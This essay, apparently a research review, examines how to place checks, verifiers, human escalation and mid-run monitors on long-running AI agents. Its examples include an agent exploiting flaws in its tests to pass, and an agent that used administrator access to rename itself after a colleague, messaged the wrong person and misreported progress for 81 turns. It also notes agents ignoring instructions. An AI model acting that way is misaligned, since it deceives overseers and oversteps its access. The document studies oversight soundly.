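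The results would soon go out of date, however. Analysts could use Swain and Guttmann's tables for decades because operators in 2020 were much like operators in 1983. An agent's error rates apply to only one version of one model, and the hard steps can differ even between models available at the same time. Overall reliability may change more slowly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which compares 15 agents on two benchmarks, finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. The hard steps could still change, though, so a table of step error rates would need new measurements for each model.

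The performance-shaping factors would also have to change. Fatigue and badly lit control rooms have no obvious counterpart in a language model, but task length does matter. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, lengthening the task multiplied one model's failure rate on one group of steps by about 7, and another model's failure rate on a different group by about 4.5. These figures work like SPAR-H's multipliers, but there is no reason to expect one value to suit every model.

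A more basic difficulty is that THERP needs a procedure to analyse. An agent fixing a bug doesn't follow written steps as a reactor operator does. It chooses its own, and may take a different route on its next run. Bell and Swain allow for activities without a written procedure but warn that analysing them takes much more effort. Among agent tasks, THERP best fits those like the aircraft emergency checklists in *AeroCopilotBench*, where the steps are known in advance and a researcher can count how often a model omits each one. For open-ended work, analysts could give probabilities to broad stages such as diagnosis and testing, but they would not know where within a stage the risk lies.

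Bell and Swain also exclude sabotage from THERP and assume that staff who depart from a procedure believe they are acting in the plant's interest. The handbook's tables therefore don't cover an agent that deliberately exploits a flaw in its tests to pass.

Dependence carries over more easily, because researchers can measure it. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, errors were much more common after a wrong step than after a correct one. Putting the two error rates into THERP's formula gives a d of 39%, between moderate and high dependence. The terminal runs give 56%, slightly above high. Both values probably overstate how much one error causes the next, since some tasks were harder from the start. When a second agent checks the first, the relevant number is how often it misses the errors that the first one missed. If both agents use the same model, the checker's miss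 rate on errors in general could be a poor guide to that number.

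## Does it pay to concentrate checks on a few steps?

If a few hard steps decide the outcome of most long tasks, checking only those steps should prevent most failures with a fraction of the work of checking every step. A check here is anything that examines an action before the agent takes it and can substitute a different one, such as drawing more samples from the same model, calling a stronger model or asking a person.

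### What three checks are worth

If each check removes 90% of the errors on the step it covers, it raises the success rate from 80% to 98% on one of profile B's hard steps, but only from 98.62% to 99.86% on one of profile A's steps.

| Where the checks go | Success in A | Success in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 50% | 50% |
| Three steps picked at random | 52% | 52% |
| One hard step and two easy ones | (has no hard steps) | 61% |
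| Two hard steps and one easy one | (has no hard steps) | 75% |
| All three hard steps | (has no hard steps) | 92% |
| All 50 steps | 93% | 94% |

In B, three checks on the hard steps do nearly as well as 50 checks. But the team has to know which steps are hard, since three checks placed at random help no more in B than in A. A team that recognises only one of the hard steps gets about a quarter of the benefit.

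Checks can also replace a right action with a wrong one. If that happens to 1% of the right actions checked, checking all 50 steps brings either profile's success rate to only about 57%. Checking just B's three hard steps still brings its success rate to 90%. So an imperfect check can work better on three steps than on 50, even if the other 47 checks used no resources.

The gain from a single check is

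e × r × S

where e is the chance of an error at the step, r is the share of those errors that the check repairs, and S is the chance that all the other steps go right. For a hard step in B this is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.63, or about 11 percentage points. For a step in A it is 0.6 points. An agent's designers have to estimate these quantities while the run is going on, and most of the available signals address only e.

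### Signals from the model's own uncertainty

The cheapest signal comes from the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next token. Their entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one of the two has a 99% chance, H is 0.06. Token-level signals work well for allocating samples on single questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) used a related measure, based on the gap between token scores, to decide early which sampled answers deserved more computation. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 points.

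Probability-based measures seem to work much less well for an agent's steps. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested several on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The best measure for each model predicted failure of the current subgoal with an AUC of 0.49 for one model and 0.54 for another, where guessing scores 0.5. One likely reason is that entropy also reflects choices of wording. A model can give "click" and "press" similar probabilities while giving the wrong button a probability near 1.

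A pivotal token is one that sharply changes the chance of success, like the cliff tokens that Ko, Kang and Lee looked for in maths problems. Researchers find such tokens by continuing the text many times from before and after each candidate, which is far too slow for choosing which steps to check during a run. A pivotal token also need not have high entropy, since the model may give it a high probability.

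Disagreement between samples is a more direct measure of whether the model would act differently on another try. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) drew several candidate actions at each step of a web-browsing agent's run, grouped those with the same meaning and counted the votes. They computed the entropy of the votes and the margin, which is the winner's share minus the runner-up's. Five samples that all agree have an entropy of 0 and a margin of 1, while a 3–1–1 split has an entropy of 0.95 and a margin of 0.4. Failed runs had higher entropy and smaller margins than successful runs, especially at later steps.

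Checking for disagreement between samples catches steps on which the model could go either way, but misses those on which it makes the same mistake every time. Comparing whole runs has the same limitation. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agents were right 41–65% of the time on questions where ten runs took four or more different paths, and 82–87% of the time where they took at most two, so 13–18% of the answers to the consistent questions were still wrong. Measuring disagreement also takes a lot of compute, because the agent has to draw extra samples at every step to find out which steps need them.

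Asking an agent how confident it is takes almost no extra work. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested agents' stated confidence with four models on runs of up to 50 steps. It did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The agents could also be overconfident late in a run, and averaging over all stages hid this.

Even accurate confidence ratings for single steps can't be combined into a rating for the whole run unless we know how much the errors cluster in the same runs. Suppose an agent rates every step of a ten-step task at 90%, and exactly 90% of its steps are right. If its errors are independent, it completes the task in about 35% of runs. If all its errors fall in one run out of ten, it completes the task in 90% of runs.

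### A second model's opinion

A verifier is a separate model that reads the record so far and scores the agent's proposed action. Because it did not choose the action, it can give a low score to one that the agent was confident in. However, it misses errors that it would have made too, and these shared errors can matter more than the verifier's own error rate, as THERP's dependence formula illustrates.

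General-purpose models aren't very good at spotting mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to judge whole software runs, about half of which contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the runs with a mistake, but 39% of the runs it flagged had none. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. A verifier like GPT-5.5 would use much of a small budget on sound steps, while one like Claude Opus 4.6 would miss most errors.

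### Checks on actions that change something

None of these signals reflects what an action does. A simple alternative is to check every action that changes the environment, such as cancelling a booking, issuing a refund or deleting a file, and to let the agent read and search without checks. A list of tools is often enough to tell the two kinds of action apart.

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on τ-bench's simulated airline and retail tasks. They compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task, and call the failed run's first differing action a decisive deviation. This is much looser than the definition of a decisive error, because nobody corrects the action and replays the run. Even a harmless extra search would count if it were the first difference.

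Their main result uses a simpler count. For each run, they counted the state-changing actions and measured how far that count was from the count in a successful run of the same task. They did the same for all other actions and used both differences to predict success. The table converts their odds ratios into probabilities for a run that would otherwise succeed half the time.

| Model and tasks | One state-changing action too many or too few | One other action too many or too few |
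| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, airline | 12% | 49% |
| GPT-5, retail | 26% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 8% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 4% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 7% | 48% |

State-changing actions made up only 14–18% of all steps. A mismatch in their number cut the odds of success by 87–96% on airline tasks and 55–92% on retail tasks, while a mismatch in other actions cut the odds by at most 19%.

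The contrast comes partly from how the benchmark scores runs. A run on τ-bench passes if the database ends in the right state, so a missing or unwanted change to the database means failure almost by definition. The agent may have made the mistake earlier, for instance by misreading the refund policy. In the bug-fixing runs that Shen and colleagues restarted, 81% of the steps with the largest drop in the chance of success were read-only. So when a state-changing action is wrong, the error may more often have begun at an earlier step.

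Actions that change the database are still a good place for a check, because an error from any earlier step can affect the database only through one of them. Around these actions, the SABER system uses a second model to restate the proposed action in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. The system also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before the action and trims old material from the agent's context. Cuadron and colleagues had found many faulty tasks in τ-bench, so they corrected them and tested SABER on both the original and corrected versions.

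| Corrected tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, without SABER | 58.5% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| Airline, with SABER | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Retail, without SABER | 66.9% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Retail, with SABER | 77.7% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost slightly on retail tasks. With Qwen3-Thinking on the airline tasks, reminders alone raised success from 58% to 68%, confirmation alone to 69%, and both together to 79%. On the retail tasks, either one alone brought success to about 81%, but both together reached only 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, where there is no user to ask, reminders alone raised Qwen3-Thinking's success from 42.6% to 45.1%.

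These results show that the safeguards help, but not whether state-changing actions are the best place for them, because no version of the experiment placed the same safeguards on every step or on random steps. Asking the simulated user also gives the agent information it lacked. GPT-5 gained 17 points on the original airline tasks but only 3 on the corrected ones, perhaps because the original instructions were often ambiguous and asking the user clarified them.

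### Why more samples can't rescue every step

Once a signal has flagged a step, the usual way to improve the action is to draw more samples from the same model and choose one. This works only if the model sometimes gets the step right. The table assumes five independent samples and the worst case, in which all the wrong samples agree.

| Chance that one sample is right | At least one of five is right | The right action wins the vote |
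| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 99.97% | 94% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle column shows the limit for a perfect judge of the five candidates. If the model can't do the step, r is zero however good the judge is, and the money is wasted on the steps with the highest risk. Disagreement between samples also fails as a signal on these steps. At a 5% chance of success, all five samples are wrong and unanimous 77% of the time, so a system that relies on disagreement won't trigger further checks.

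Extra samples therefore help with steps of intermediate difficulty. For single questions, *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) reports that moving samples from questions whose first answers all agreed to questions whose first answers differed raised average accuracy for all five models tested, but the gains shrank as the total number of samples grew. For an agent, drawing more samples at every step can lower the success rate. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of samples per step from 1 to 20 and took the majority choice, success on a set of real websites fell from 22.6% to 15.1%, and the agent used about 21 times as many tokens. They suspect that similar actions with different wording split the vote.

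An impossible step needs something the model doesn't have, such as a fact from the environment, a stronger model or a person who knows the answer.

### Selected steps against all steps

The closest test of the few-steps view is to compare checking selected steps with checking every step. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to score each action a coding agent proposed. The agent carried out high-scoring actions immediately. If the score fell below a threshold, the agent generated alternatives and the small model chose among them.

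On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.5% to 77.2%. The agent drew alternatives on only 3.4% of its steps, one to two per run, and the total cost rose by 9%. Comparing three candidates at every step gave a success rate of 75.3% with one verifier, at 3.4 times the original cost, and 76.4% with another, at 2.3 times. The choice of steps also seems to have mattered. In a preliminary trial, checking the steps that close a run, about 4% of the total, raised the success rate to 76.6%, while checking at regular intervals did not produce the same gain.

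But the differences are small compared with the noise. The unchecked agent's results had a spread of 1.4 points, nearly as large as the gain. A version that checked only one step per five runs reached 76.9%, which suggests that chance accounts for part of the improvement. However, a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained a similar 1.7 points without separate tuning of the threshold. Zou and colleagues also understate the cost of checking, because they set the small model's cost at zero even though it reads every step.

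Even at face value, these checks removed about 7% of the agent's failures, while three well-placed checks in profile B remove 84%. The verifier may have missed most of the hard steps, or the alternatives may have been no better than the original actions. Most of the failures may also not have come from a few steps.

Lee and colleagues compared checking only some steps with checking every step in tasks on websites. The check was a further call to the same model, which read the candidate actions and picked one. With five candidates per step, checking only when the vote between them was close gave better results on both sets of tasks than checking every step, and used 4–8% fewer tokens.

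Too much checking did harm here. In one run, nine of ten samples agreed on the right action, but the arbiter chose the tenth sample's action, which made the run fail. Overall, agents succeeded on 46.9% of tasks when the arbiter never overruled a clear majority and on 35.0% when it did so at least once. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks.

The result supports skipping the easy steps more than it supports concentrating on a few, because the arbiter still ruled on 40–60% of steps. The best scores also come from picking the best of several thresholds. On the simpler set of websites, the best threshold scored 47.9% and the average over all thresholds was 45.6%, compared with 42.8% when the arbiter ruled on every step. The agent also drew five samples at every step, so it used about four times as many tokens as an agent that took its first idea. That simpler agent succeeded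 38.8% of the time.

### Selected steps against random ones

Comparing the steps a signal selects with random steps chosen at the same rate shows whether the signal carries any information. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters carried out short office tasks and handed uncertain steps to a model about five times as large. The system chose these steps by combining token probabilities, disagreement, tool-call format checks, the state of the run and the riskiness of the action.

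The small model alone completed 48% of the tasks and the large one 82%. When the large model took over 30% of the steps, success was 69% if the signal was used to choose those steps and 60% if they were chosen at random. That difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval (−0.6 to 18.8 points) includes zero. The tasks were also short, with about four steps each.

On longer tasks, LEASH compares a weak agent's internal activations with those from the agent's own past successes and failures. When the activations look too much like those from the failures, it hands the rest of the task to Claude Opus 5. With four different weak agents, LEASH scored 6.6 to 11.9 points higher than random handovers made about as often.

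| Agent and tasks | Share selected | No selective help | Comparison | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.7, bug fixing | 3.4% of steps | 75.5% | Every step: 76.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, bug fixing | 3.6% of steps | 72.6% | Every step: 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Web agent, simpler websites | About half of steps | 42.4% | Every step: 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Web agent, real websites | About half of steps | 20.2% | Every step: 27.4% | 32.0% |
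| Small Qwen2.5, office tasks | 30% of steps | 48% | Random steps: 60% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, computer use | 64% of tasks | 37.4% | Random tasks: 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-3, computer use | 43% of tasks | 45.0% | Random tasks: 55.4% | 66.0% |

For the web agent, the column without selective help shows the result of a majority vote over five samples. For the bug-fixing agents, "every step" shows the result from the better of the two verifiers.

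LEASH's advantage over random handovers is larger than the benefit of good timing alone. After a LEASH handover, the weak model remains as an observer and can make the strong agent reconsider, while the random handovers apparently had no observer. Without the observer, the Qwen3.5-35B agent reached 67.9%, 6 points more than with random handovers. This comparison also tests whether LEASH picks the right tasks, since the strong agent takes all the remaining steps after a handover.

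To isolate the effect of timing, Wang and colleagues shuffled the moments of handover in the tasks that LEASH handed over most often. Success fell from 64.6% to 60.4%, and the cost rose. So timing matters, but perhaps less than which task is handed over. For one of two weak agents, LEASH's signal identified tasks that the agent would fail clearly better than it identified failing subgoals during the run (AUCs of 0.75 and 0.61). For the other agent, the two were nearly the same (0.60 and 0.58). These results fit the view that difficulty belongs to whole tasks at least as well as the view that it belongs to a few steps.

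### Choosing among finished runs

Some systems let the agent finish several runs and keep the best one, so they don't have to find the hard steps. Scout, the small model that Rahman and colleagues trained, can pick the best run by estimating the probability that each one is correct. On Terminal-Bench, choosing among five runs per task raised the success rate from 81.8%, which Claude Opus 4.6 achieves with a single run, to 90.2%. On SWE-bench, choosing among three runs per task raised it from 75.6% to 78.0%.

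Scout learned from labels of single steps, but it selects among whole runs rather than checking each step. It doesn't interrupt a run or correct an action, and the user pays for every run it discards. The gain on SWE-bench also shrinks to 1.2 points against Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reached 76.8% with one run. Selection can make up for a slip because another run will probably avoid it, but it can't help if all the runs fail at the same hard step.

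### Correcting an agent in mid-run

Wink, a system used at Meta, tries to correct coding agents after they make a mistake. An observer model reads the run every few steps while the agent keeps working, and if it finds a problem, it inserts advice into the agent's context. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) found misbehaviour in about 29% of coding agents' runs. Most of it consisted of ignored instructions, failed tool calls and endless loops.

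According to a language-model judge, agents recovered in 90.9% of runs where the observer intervened once and 79.1% of runs where it intervened several times. An agent counted as recovered if it made progress and did not repeat the fault within 15 steps, even if it did not complete the task. Some agents would have recovered without advice. In a separate test, the observer found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its inspections when it stayed silent and 15.1% when it gave advice, about a fifth less.

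A 15-day comparison on live traffic gave similarly modest results. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, token use fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Among the failed recoveries that the team examined by hand, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice (37%). Wink's regular inspections use few enough resources to run throughout the task, and it intervenes only selectively. This works better for loops and failed commands, which leave visible traces, than for wrong decisions that look plausible.

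### Deciding what deserves a person's time

People are the most expensive checkers, so the choice of steps matters most for them. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes a rule in which an agent asks a human when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of an error and the cost of the human's time. If a review always repairs an error, the break-even threshold is

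1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

With reviews at $2 and a failed run at $50, the threshold for reviewing a step is a 96% success rate. B's three hard steps fall below it. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, reviewing those steps costs $6 per run and prevents about $21 in losses. A fails just as often as B, but none of its steps fall below the threshold. Reviewing all 50 would cost $100 per run and prevent about $22 in losses, so A isn't worth reviewing at these prices.

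The rule needs an agent that can judge its own accuracy, and *Act or Escalate?* found that models vary widely in when they escalate. The rule also treats every error as repairable. LEASH has the same limitation because its signal estimates the weak agent's risk of failure, and the strong agent may fail at the same point. Lin and colleagues argue that the useful quantity is the "intervention advantage", or how much acting now would change the outcome. In the formula for the gain from a check, that change depends on r and S as well as e.

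*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) applies the same idea to human review of model outputs. It ranks outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could help, how much harm an error would do and how much effort the review would take. When 20% of outputs could be reviewed, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another. The better result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

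### Errors that raise no doubt

The most serious objection to selective checking is that the worst errors may look like ordinary steps. When an agent is confidently wrong, it produces low entropy, unanimous samples and a high confidence rating, so the wrong step goes unchecked. In B, success is at most 75% if the signal always misses one hard step, and at most 61% if it always misses two.

Wang and colleagues, whose study of 95 failed runs came up earlier, describe an agent that behaved this way. Its task was to use a company's chat system to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

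These confident errors seem common. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, agents rarely noticed a mistake unless the environment reported an error, and 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct.

Checks can also be assigned by a step's consequences instead of the agent's doubt. Of the 98 actions the agent took in the chat system, only two changed anything outside the agent, namely the new account name and the message to the wrong person. Requiring confirmation for such actions would have stopped it at the first. Younesi combined the two approaches by demanding more confidence for risky actions. On 52 single-step tasks, this reduced wrong risky actions from eight to two, while handing over random steps reduced them to about six. But consequences are a poor guide in research or diagnosis, where an agent can go wrong for a long time while only reading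 and reasoning.

Another reply is that an error the agent doesn't notice can still leave evidence, as happened in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. A separate reader that looks for contradictions could catch errors that uncertainty signals miss, though it may overlook the same evidence if it shares the agent's assumptions.

Tests and other feedback from the environment avoid that problem where they exist, because a test can fail even when nobody suspected a mistake. But they can't catch a failure to meet a requirement that nobody thought to test.

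Selective checking also makes it hard to know how many errors it misses, because nobody checks the unflagged steps. Using a small share of the checks on randomly chosen unflagged steps would show how common those errors are. If 300 sampled steps contain no errors, the error rate among all unflagged steps is below 1% with 95% confidence. But at an error rate of 1% per step, an agent still fails about 40% of its 50-step tasks if every error is fatal, so even that result would not show that the unflagged steps are safe to ignore.
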